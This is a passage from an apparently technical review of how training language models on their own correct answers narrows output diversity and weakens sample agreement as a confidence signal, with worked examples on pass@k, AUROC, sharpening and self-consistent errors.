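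All three declined as training went on. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model came to put most of its probability on a single reasoning trace, not just on a single answer.

Answer diversity is only loosely related to the agreement rate. If 90 of 100 samples agree and the other ten each give a different answer, answer diversity is 0.11 and the agreement rate is 0.90. If the samples are spread almost evenly over eleven answers, answer diversity is still 0.11, but the agreement rate is about 0.10.

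The average error rate across test problems also fell, but the rates for individual problems increasingly clustered near 0 and 1. Dang and colleagues attribute the two peaks to the model oversampling one guess per problem, which makes ρ high if the guess is right and low if it is wrong. But a model whose wrong answers all differ could have the same low ρ on hard problems, so the histogram alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The fall in answer diversity favours their explanation.

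Further reinforcement learning did not reliably restore coverage. Dang and colleagues continued training several checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k could still decrease.

They saw a milder effect in a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, which contains mathematics, science and programming questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and drew 40 samples for each of the 30 problems in AIME24. Pass@1 rose steadily. Gains in pass@16 and pass@32 slowed early, but neither figure fell, even though the share of different answers among the samples did. A loss of variety therefore need not lower pass@k, although 30 problems are too few to measure either trend precisely.

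### Repeated training on a model's own correct answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied training on self-generated data and found a pattern they called "self-improvement reversal". They first fine-tuned each model on reference solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 solutions to every training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. Unlike in Yuan and colleagues' RFT, each round continued from the current model and added no reference solutions.

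Accuracy rose in these runs. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went from 61.8% on GSM8K after the first round to a best of 68.9%. The gains tended to level off after four or five rounds, much as the gains from ReST-EM shrank after the first couple in Singh and colleagues' experiments. (The figures are for greedy answers, which Wu and colleagues report as pass@1.)

After each round of fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues drew 50 solutions per problem from the Mistral model. For correct and incorrect solutions separately, they measured the share of distinct word sequences, the average difference in meaning between solutions and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three measures declined with each round for both groups.

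Filtering by correctness doesn't explain the loss of diversity among correct solutions, because it preserves their relative frequencies. The low sampling temperature, 0.75, probably contributed. Four rounds of exact imitation at that temperature would turn a 2-to-1 preference between two tokens into about 9 to 1.

The loss of diversity among incorrect solutions is more relevant to the agreement rate, but the measures compare the solutions' text, not their final answers. Two wrong solutions can use similar words and end in different numbers, so the result doesn't establish that the wrong answers came to match.

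Wu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the other. Variety also declined with DPO, although the solutions varied slightly more in meaning than with plain fine-tuning. The same happened when they alternated DPO and fine-tuning, including in a run with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

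Their test on harder questions is consistent with a widening spread in ρ. They trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Repeated fine-tuning lowered overall accuracy on these problems, and the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods.

To test whether later models had learned to solve new problems, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first-round model did not. They then drew up to 64 samples per problem from the first-round model. Its pass@64 was close to 100%, so it could already produce correct answers to nearly all of these problems. They conclude that self-training mostly made the model better at selecting among answers it could already produce.

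Pass@64 is a generous test of that claim, because a model with a ρ of only 0.05 passes it 96% of the time. The set also includes only problems on which the later model improved. The curves describe the first model's pass@k, so they don't show whether the later models' pass@k fell. The experiment does establish that, with self-generated data, accuracy rose while variety fell.

Majority votes give indirect evidence about RFT itself. Yuan and colleagues found that RFT raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 100 samples by 3.3 to 4.7 points for all four models that gained in greedy accuracy. Vote accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 61.7% to 65.4% for LLaMA2-13B.

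RFT therefore did not make the samples so alike that voting became worse. But voting accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. If the right answer to a question has probability 0.1 and a wrong answer has probability 0.6, the vote is almost always wrong. Lowering 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the vote's accuracy but reduces pass@32 on that question by 69 points.

### Self-distillation from correct samples

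Self-distillation with sampled demonstrations is a different way to train a model on its own correct solutions. The model writes several solutions to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model then reads one of the correct solutions in its prompt as a demonstration and assigns probabilities to every token of the other solutions. Training moves the original model, which does not see the demonstration, towards the copy's probabilities.

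*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares this method with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, using 16 samples per test question. The table shows results averaged over the four subjects, and its last column is pass@1 divided by pass@16. This ratio is roughly the share of correct samples on questions the model solved at least once, because questions with no correct samples add nothing to pass@1.

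| Model | Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Right samples on solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 92% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% | 92% |

Self-distillation had the higher pass@1 for both models, although the lead for Qwen3-8B was within the variation between runs. GRPO had the higher pass@16 for both. The difference was largest for Olmo on biology, where self-distillation had a pass@1 of 53.4% and a pass@16 of 56.4%. All 16 samples were therefore wrong on about 44% of the questions, and about 95% of the samples were right on the rest. GRPO had a pass@1 of 50.2% and a pass@16 of 80.9%. On materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo model scored higher on both measures.

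Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the demonstrations. The copy favours solutions like the demonstration in its prompt, which is usually a common type of solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward is the same for all correct solutions. In a separate experiment, using correct and varied demonstrations from other models did not restore variety.

That experiment used a synthetic task in which a model finds a path through a graph. Each route consists of items from one category, such as birds or fruits, so the number of categories across 64 samples measures how many strategies the model tries. Self-distilled models scored lowest on this measure. They also failed on test graphs where the researchers had removed an edge from each route to one of the two targets, which left fewer valid paths.

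A model's samples can vary more in wording and still solve fewer questions between them. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher average entropy per token than the GRPO models but a lower pass@16.

Self-distillation and GRPO had similar pass@1 but clearly different pass@16. The results do not show that self-distillation reduced coverage below its starting point, because they compare it with GRPO and not with the model before training. The finding applies to RFT only by analogy, since RFT trains on the correct solutions themselves and not on token probabilities from a prompted copy of the model.

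### Is the fall general?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published objection in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They re-evaluated recent reasoning models under uniform conditions and, for four of them, compared pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 with the scores of the model each was trained from. Three of the four, Open-RS3, DeepScaleR and II-Thought, were trained by reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The fourth, s1.1-7B, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's traces, though the table's caption describes all four as products of reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the change in pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, in percentage points.

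| Test | Open-RS3 | DeepScaleR | II-Thought | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +1.5 / −0.6 / +1.5 | +9.0 / +0.6 / +0.2 | +2.5 / −3.5 / −3.6 | +5.7 / +10.9 / +13.5 |
| AIME 2025 | −1.0 / +0.4 / +1.4 | +4.4 / +3.6 / +2.2 | +0.8 / +0.5 / +1.2 | +11.9 / +10.5 / +10.4 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.9 / −0.2 / +0.4 | +6.1 / −1.8 / −1.7 | +6.3 / +0.7 / +0.2 | +5.8 / +9.6 / +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent collapse, and the table supports them, since pass@10 rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. For s1.1-7B it rose by about ten points or more on every test, so supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions can greatly increase coverage.

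In three of their nine comparisons that involve reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose while pass@5 fell: Open-RS3 and II-Thought on AIME 2024, and DeepScaleR on AMC 2023. These results contradict their claim that whenever pass@k fell, pass@1 fell too.

These falls are too small to count as evidence of collapse. The tests have only 30 or 40 problems each, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs that differed only in the random seed. An average over ten such runs would still be uncertain by roughly 2 to 5 points. The same noise could hide a real decline of a few points, so it also weakens the case against collapse.

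DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 shrinks from 9.0 points at pass@1 to 0.2 at pass@10. The shrinkage is also ambiguous because two models' pass@k curves usually converge as k grows. Both approach 100% on the problems they can solve at all, so a smaller gain at larger k is normal even without any loss of variety.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why some found a fall and others did not.

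A decline in pass@k at large k can go undetected in an experiment that uses only small k. In Chen and colleagues' run without reasoning traces, pass@16 was still rising in the second epoch, when pass@4K was already falling. Hochlehnert and colleagues stopped at ten samples, so they could have missed such a decline.

Dang and colleagues measured how far pass@k fell from its peak during fine-tuning, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much it changed from the model before training. Both results can hold for the same run if pass@k first climbs well above its initial value and then loses part of the gain. The three reinforcement-learning models had also been through supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs before reinforcement learning began, so a comparison with that starting point can't detect any narrowing caused by the supervised stage.

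Within a single training run, pass@k tends to fall late. When Dang and colleagues trained small models for ten epochs, pass@k at large k peaked and then declined. In Chen and colleagues' run without traces, it dropped furthest in the later epochs. Wu and colleagues also saw variety shrink step by step over repeated rounds, but they did not track the later models' pass@k.

Dang and colleagues found that pass@k fell in models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters but only improved more slowly in a model with 7 billion. However, the larger model was also trained on different data for fewer epochs and evaluated on a different test. Chen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model also lost much of its pass@256, so size alone doesn't prevent the decline.

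The decline in pass@k was much smaller when Chen and colleagues' solutions included reasoning traces, and when each question in Nguyen and colleagues' training set came with both types of solution. The closest comparison for RFT itself is Gurung and colleagues' experiment on hard programming problems. Drawing 64 samples per problem instead of four before filtering avoided most of the loss in pass@64 and gave a larger gain in pass@1.

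## How a narrower answer distribution changes what agreement tells us

When ten samples all miss a question, they may give ten different answers or the same answer ten times. Pass@10 is 0 in both cases, because it depends only on whether any sample is right. The agreement rate is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a user who relies on agreement would doubt the answer only in the first. A fall in pass@k after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether agreement has become a worse guide to correctness.

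### What pass@k implies about repeated errors

Suppose the modal answer to a question is wrong and has probability m. All k samples give that answer with probability m^k, and in that case none of them is right. The chance that every sample misses is therefore at least m^k, so

pass@k ≤ 1 − m^k

The two sides are equal when the model gives only one wrong answer to the question, since m is then 1 − ρ. Repeated errors therefore limit pass@k on the questions where they occur, but the limit is low only when nearly every sample gives the same wrong answer.

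| Probability of the wrong modal answer (m) | Highest possible pass@10 | Highest possible pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.80 | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 65.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.1% | 80.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 27.5% |

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, its agreement rate on that question is about 0.9, which many users would trust. Its pass@32 on the question can still be almost 97% if the remaining samples are correct. A high pass@k at large k therefore rules out errors that nearly every sample repeats, but not other confident errors.

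A low pass@k does not prove that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Suppose that on a hard question, the probability ρ that a sampled answer is correct falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 20 wrong answers. Pass@10 falls from 65% to 1%. But before and after the change, the most common of the ten answers usually appears only two or three times, so users can still see from the low agreement that the answer may be wrong.

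If all k samples are wrong, the chance that they all give the modal answer is (m/(1 − ρ))^k, where ρ is the probability of a correct answer and m is the probability of the modal answer. With ρ = 0.05 and k = 10, that chance is 58% for a question with m = 0.9 and 0.2% for one with m = 0.5. Pass@k is the same for both questions because it depends only on ρ and k. It therefore gives only an upper bound on how many questions in a test set get the same wrong answer from all k samples.

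The inequality assumes the samples are independent draws from one answer distribution. This holds by construction when a program samples one model repeatedly with one prompt, but can fail when the samples come from different prompts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers a fixed distribution can explain. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate the model's accuracy and its preference among the wrong answers, then simulated independent draws from these estimates and compared them with another batch.

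The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers for five openly available models sampled with one fixed prompt setup. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from data that 53 people collected, each with their own prompts, and that Ding (2026) released with *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. A simulation that let the preferences vary between batches more than accounted for the missing agreement. Zhang and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the collection method, but their results support using the inequality when one prompt produces all the samples.

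### A simple model of sharpening

To see how narrowing affects the ranking of right and wrong answers, suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of every answer to a power β and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p′(a) = p(a)^β / Σ p(b)^β

The sum runs over all possible answers b. Here β is an exponent, not the KL penalty it denoted earlier. At β = 1 the distribution stays the same, and larger values move probability towards the most probable answer.

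The formula is an idealisation, adapted from work on whole responses. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) starts from the conjecture that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model's distribution. If so, sampling from the original model's distribution raised to a power should have the same effect without training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calls this sharpened distribution the power distribution and proves that it is the optimum of the self-reward training described earlier.

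In this example, a large test set has equal numbers of four types of question. Each question has two possible answers, and the right one has probability 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the type. The model gives k = 10 samples per question, and training sharpens every answer distribution with β = 8. The user accepts the most common answer and uses its share of the ten samples as the confidence score.

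| ρ before | Modal answer | Its probability before | Its probability after | pass@10 before | pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.962 | 99.4% | 31.8% |
| 0.7 | right | 0.7 | 0.999 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | right | 0.8 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | right | 0.9 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Sharpening pushes the probability of a right answer towards 1 where it started above 0.5 and towards 0 where it started below. This gives the two peaks that Dang and colleagues found in their histograms. The totals for the test set are:

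| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| pass@10 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the modal answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean confidence score | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Share of questions with ten matching samples | 12% | 92% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 99% | 81% |

Pass@1 rises because the most common answer is correct for three of the four question types. Training doesn't change which answer is most common, so the accuracy of that answer stays at 75%. But unanimous agreement becomes a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Before training, few questions got unanimous answers, and those answers were right 99% of the time. After training, nearly every question gets a unanimous answer, and 81% of those answers are right.

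Before sharpening, a right modal answer outscores the wrong one with probability 0.68, 0.84 or 0.95, depending on the right answer's type and counting ties as half. AUROC is the average of these figures. After sharpening, the samples for right modal answers are almost always unanimous. The samples for the wrong answer are unanimous with probability m^k = 0.962^10 = 0.68, so it ties in 68% of comparisons and scores lower in nearly all the others. AUROC is therefore about 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66.

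The same calculation gives a lower bound on AUROC in terms of pass@k. If every right modal answer is unanimous, AUROC equals 1 minus half the average of m^k over the questions with wrong modal answers. By the inequality above, AUROC is then at least (1 + pass@k)/2, where pass@k is averaged over those same questions. So if the model often finds the right answer to these questions within k tries, ties can't lower AUROC much. If its pass@k on them is near zero, AUROC can fall to about 0.5, but only if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to each question.

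### Where the model departs from real training

The formula sharpens the distribution over answers, but real training acts on traces, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose one trace with probability 0.3 leads to answer X, and seven traces with probability 0.1 each lead to answer Y. Raising the answer probabilities to the power 4 and renormalizing gives Y a probability of 0.97. Doing the same to the trace probabilities gives X a probability of 0.92, because no single trace to Y is as likely as the one to X. Sharpening traces can therefore change the most likely answer, which sharpening answers never does, and so change the accuracy of a majority vote.

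Lowering the sampling temperature has yet another effect, because it sharpens one token at a time without accounting for what follows. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example in which one possible first token leads to uncertain continuations. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing gives that token a probability of 0.213, while sampling at the matching temperature of 1/2 gives it 0.308. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap depends on how spread out each token's continuations are.

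A single exponent for every question is also unrealistic. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy P on a question changes with the exponent at the rate P(1 − P)δ, where δ is the average log-probability of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. More sharpening therefore helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. They tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH problems. Of the five problems they plotted, one did best at 16, one already reached perfect accuracy at 2, and three did best at an intermediate value. The formula for answers can't produce a peak at an intermediate exponent when there are only two possible answers, because accuracy then moves in one direction as β grows.

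It also hasn't been established that training produces a power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the usual samplers don't reach this distribution with realistic amounts of compute. They then fine-tuned models to match it directly, and the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. RFT in particular may not produce a power distribution, because exact filtering removes wrong answers without sharpening the distribution over correct traces. The power-distribution model can show how narrowing affects agreement, but it doesn't predict how much a particular training run will change it.

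The example also scores the model's most probable answer, whereas a real user sees only the most frequent of ten samples. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer wins the vote in 17% of batches and ties in another 20%. After sharpening, it almost never wins or ties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found the same effect with temperature, as the vote reached its final accuracy with fewer samples at lower temperatures. Narrowing therefore makes the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, but the agreement rate becomes a worse estimate of whether that answer is right.

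### Saturation

In the sharpening example, discrimination falls only because too many questions reach the maximum score for ten samples to tell them apart (saturation). The wrong modal answer still has a lower probability (0.962) than any right one (at least 0.999), so with unlimited samples AUROC would be 1 both before and after sharpening. With 100 samples per question, it is already about 0.98 before and 0.99 after.

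If a model gives its most common answer with probability m, a user needs about 3/(1 − m) samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. That is 30 samples at m = 0.9 and 300 at m = 0.99. If training raises a wrong answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the user therefore needs ten times as many samples to have the same chance of seeing disagreement. More samples don't help the user identify the wrong answer by agreement if it is at least as probable as the most common answers to other questions that the model gets right.

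*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of sample size on three reasoning models. On psychology questions, the average AUROC of the agreement rate was 63.3% with two samples, 70.0% with five and 72.5% with eight, so going from five to eight samples helped much less than going from two to five. These figures don't show where the AUROC levels off, and there is no comparison with the same models before fine-tuning.

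A few samples from a larger model can all agree on nearly every question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave five identical answers to 97.4% of the 77 questions on a law-school admission test. It missed two questions, both with five matching samples, so the AUROC of agreement as a predictor of correctness works out to 0.49, about chance. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but they illustrate how agreement can fail to help a user find a very accurate model's mistakes.

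Ties also make the AUROC depend on how researchers compute it. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) found that, on 50 GSM8K problems, handling ties correctly raised the AUROC of agreement from 0.870 to 0.919 with four samples and from 0.926 to 0.945 with eight. Since a narrower answer distribution produces more ties, a mistake in handling them could look like an effect of training.

Ding's data suggest that saturation, where scores pile up near the maximum, doesn't fully explain why agreement becomes a worse confidence signal. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement rate of 0.89 over 50 samples, against 0.82 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1-mini, a difference Ding attributes to saturation. But on AIME, the correlation was also lower for GPT-4.1, at 0.31 against 0.52, even though both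 models had a mean agreement rate of only 0.46, so saturation is an unlikely cause there. The data compare two different models rather than one model before and after training, so they can't show what fine-tuning would do.

### Reordering

Sharpening can also change which questions have the higher agreement, and drawing more samples doesn't undo that. This can happen when questions have more than two possible answers or when the sharpening exponent differs between questions. With only two answers and the same exponent, the question with the larger modal probability before sharpening always has the larger one afterward.

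| Answer probabilities before | Modal answer before | Modal answer after (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.4, then six answers at 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.91 |

In the top row, the runner-up is almost as likely as the modal answer, so it keeps a probability of 0.42 after sharpening and the modal answer gains only 0.08. In the bottom row, each rival is a quarter as likely as the modal answer before sharpening and 1/64 as likely at β = 3. The question with the higher agreement changes at a β of only about 1.4.

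If the modal answer is right in the top row and wrong in the bottom row, agreement ranked the pair correctly before training and ranks it wrongly afterward. If the modal answer is wrong in the top row and right in the bottom row, training has corrected the order. Reordering can therefore raise or lower AUROC. As β grows, the order depends more on the ratio between the top two answers, which is similar to the top-two difference that Lyu and colleagues tested as a confidence score. Whether the new order ranks answers better than the original agreement rate depends on the questions.

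Uneven sharpening can change how questions rank by agreement, even when each has only two possible answers. Suppose the right answer to one question stays at a probability of 0.8, while training sharpens the wrong answer to another from 0.6 to 0.96 (β = 8). The wrong answer now ranks above the right one. Xiao and colleagues found that the best exponent varied a lot between problems in one dataset, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

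Drawing more samples from the fine-tuned model helps distinguish saturation from reordering. If AUROC returns to its earlier level, ties caused the fall. If it stays low even with many samples, the answer distributions have changed order or the set of errors has changed.

### A changed mix of errors

Fine-tuning that corrects some of a model's errors also changes which errors remain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Thirty of its errors are scattered, so their agreement is usually low, and AUROC for those errors against the right answers is 0.95. The other ten are repeated errors that look just like right answers, with an AUROC of 0.5. The overall AUROC is the average over all 40 errors:

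(30 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.84

Training now corrects 25 of the scattered errors, and the newly right answers score like the old right ones. Five scattered errors and ten repeated ones are left:

(5 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.65

AUROC has fallen by 0.19, more than in the sharpening example, although accuracy has risen from 60% to 85%. No question has become harder to judge, and the remaining errors have exactly the same scores as before. AUROC fell because training removed the errors that were easy to spot.

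Training could also have the opposite effect. If it corrected the ten repeated errors and left the scattered ones, AUROC would rise to 0.95. But a wrong answer that every sample repeats is probably harder for RFT to correct, because the filter has few or no correct traces to keep for that question.

A researcher can check for a changed mix by computing AUROC only on questions that the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both times. In this example, that leaves 60 right answers and 15 errors, and AUROC is 0.65 before and after training. Any fall in AUROC on this fixed set must come from changes in the scores.

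Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue more generally, in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, that AUROC values for detecting a model's mistakes aren't comparable between models. Each model makes its own mistakes, so the AUROC measures performance on a different task for each one. This objection applies directly to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

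However, AUROC doesn't always fall as accuracy rises. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 523 image classifiers, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. A drop in AUROC after fine-tuning therefore needs an explanation, and the changed mix is only one possible cause.

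### What recalibration can repair

A recalibration map, fitted on questions with known answers, replaces each confidence score with the accuracy expected at that score. In the sharpening example, a unanimous answer has a score of 1 but is right only 81% of the time, and an answer with at least one dissenting sample is right about 3% of the time. Mapping these cases to 0.81 and 0.03 restores calibration.

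The map from agreement to accuracy has to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers. A map fitted before training would give a unanimous answer 0.99, which is too high. In the changed-mix example, an old map would give estimates that are too low for high-agreement answers, because their accuracy has risen.

Recalibrating with an increasing transformation leaves AUROC at 0.66, because such transformations don't affect ranking measures (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). A transformation that isn't increasing can change the order, which would help if, for example, answers with an agreement of 0.9 were consistently less reliable than those with 0.7. But neither kind can separate answers with the same agreement.

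A user who knew β and the full answer distribution could undo the sharpening by raising every probability to the power 1/β and rescaling. That would turn the 0.58 in the reordering example back into 0.50 and restore the original order. But the user would have to estimate the distribution from samples, and small samples don't give accurate probabilities for rare answers. The answer that started at 0.05 has a probability of only 0.0006 after sharpening, so it appears about once in 1,700 samples, and a set of ten or forty will usually miss it.

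A perfectly calibrated score can also fail to tell right samples from wrong samples of the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, with a score of 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one. The agreement rate has the same limit, since it gives one number per question.

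In experiments with nine models, the method with the lowest calibration error (0.005) had the model rate its answer as 0 or 1. This method was the worst at ranking right answers above wrong answers to the same question, scoring the right answer higher in 52.2% of pairs. Another method, based on the probability the model gave to its answer being correct, had a calibration error of 0.030 but scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

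### Accuracy at a fixed answering rate

People usually use a confidence score to accept a model's highest-scoring answers and send the remaining questions to a person or a stronger model. The accuracy of the accepted answers at a fixed answering rate, such as three quarters of all questions, directly measures how well this works. Comparing models at a fixed threshold, such as an agreement of 0.9, is misleading after narrowing. In the sharpening example, the share of unanimous questions rises from 12% to 92%, so a threshold that used to be strict now accepts almost every answer.

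To work out this measure for the changed mix, assume that all right answers and repeated errors are unanimous, and that one in ten scattered errors is too. These assumptions give the AUROC values above. Before training, 73 of the 100 questions are unanimous, and 60 of those are right. After training, about 95 are unanimous, and 85 of those are right. Breaking ties at random gives the following results.

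| | Sharpening, before → after | Changed mix, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.65 |
| Accuracy, all questions answered | 75% → 75% | 60% → 85% |
| Accuracy, three quarters answered | 86% → 81% | 80% → 89% |

AUROC falls by a similar amount in both cases, but users are worse off with the sharpened model and better off with the model that makes fewer errors. AUROC gives a fair comparison when accuracy is unchanged, as it is with sharpening. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves a related result for two models of equal accuracy. One model's ROC curve is never below the other's exactly when its error rate among accepted answers is never higher at any answering rate.

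Accuracy at a fixed rate also doesn't distinguish an improvement in the model from an improvement in the confidence score. In the changed-mix example, dropping the quarter of questions with the lowest agreement raises accuracy by 20 points before training but only 4 points after it. The system has improved, but the agreement rate contributes much less to its accuracy. Reading the two measures together shows both changes.

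Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a single measure that takes account of both accuracy and ranking. At each answering rate, they compute the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, including the rejected ones in the denominator, and average this over all rates. If A is the accuracy with every question answered, the average is

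(1 − AUROC) × A × (1 − A) + (1 − A)² / 2

This is the chance that, of two randomly chosen questions, the first is an error and ranks above the second, with ties counting half. Lower is better. It rises from 0.065 to 0.096 in the sharpening example and falls from 0.119 to 0.056 with the changed mix, moving in the right direction both times. But it averages over answering rates that a user may never choose, and it still doesn't show whether a change came from accuracy or from ranking.

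Ties can also make accuracy at a fixed answering rate ambiguous. In one test in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a system with four samples per task accepted 142 of 236 tasks, and several tasks had the same score at the cutoff. Its accuracy on the accepted tasks averaged 97.3% with random tie-breaking, but could range from 95.1% to 97.9% depending on which tied tasks it accepted. In the sharpened example, 92% of the questions are tied at the top score, so at any answering rate below 92% the system chooses among them by chance.

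## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

The damage that narrowing does to agreement as a confidence signal depends on how many wrong answers the model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called these answers self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* and tested for them as follows.

1. The model answers each question once by greedy decoding, and a separate model compares the answer with the reference.
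2. For each wrong answer, the researchers draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5.
3. A language-inference model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other.
4. If the greedy answer and all 15 samples are equivalent, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent, or scattered.

The test is strict because a wrong answer needs a probability of about 0.955 to have an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples. At a probability of 0.9, it would appear in all 15 only 21% of the time. The low temperature makes repetition more likely than at temperature 1, so the counts apply only to these settings.

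Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine open models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). They used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a big model's mistakes, as in the earlier example where training removed the errors that were easy to spot.

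They then measured how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Score | Against self-consistent errors | Against scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over 10 samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
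| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered ones.

Most of that gap follows from the definition. A self-consistent error has zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight values are slightly higher, presumably because a separate set of ten samples can disagree where the 15 did not. The scores in the other rows are more informative because they don't use repeated samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers in other ways too. A classifier that also uses a second model's activations recovered some of the lost performance.

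Based on the top row, semantic entropy's AUROC over all errors would be roughly 0.80 if a fifth of those errors were self-consistent and roughly 0.63 if three fifths were.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found a similar contrast between large and small models. On ten past tests, the leading models gave five identical answers to 89–95% of questions, while small models did so on only 35–45%. Despite the leading models' high agreement, a vote over five samples corrected 18 of the roughly 28 mistakes that GPT-5 made on 1,037 questions with a single sample. Its two unanimous errors on the 77-question test were therefore not typical of its single-sample mistakes.

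### How often agreement is high on wrong answers

Counting only the errors that every sample repeats misses many others that users would also trust. Ding counted wrong majority answers with an agreement rate of at least 0.8, using 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Each of the 53 contributors ran one of three comparisons, testing both conditions on the same questions. Together they drew 265,000 samples. The table covers the GPQA questions, and each result is one contributor's 50 samples on one question. The last column is the product of the two before it.

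| Comparison | Model | Results with agreement ≥ 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong with agreement ≥ 0.8, share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
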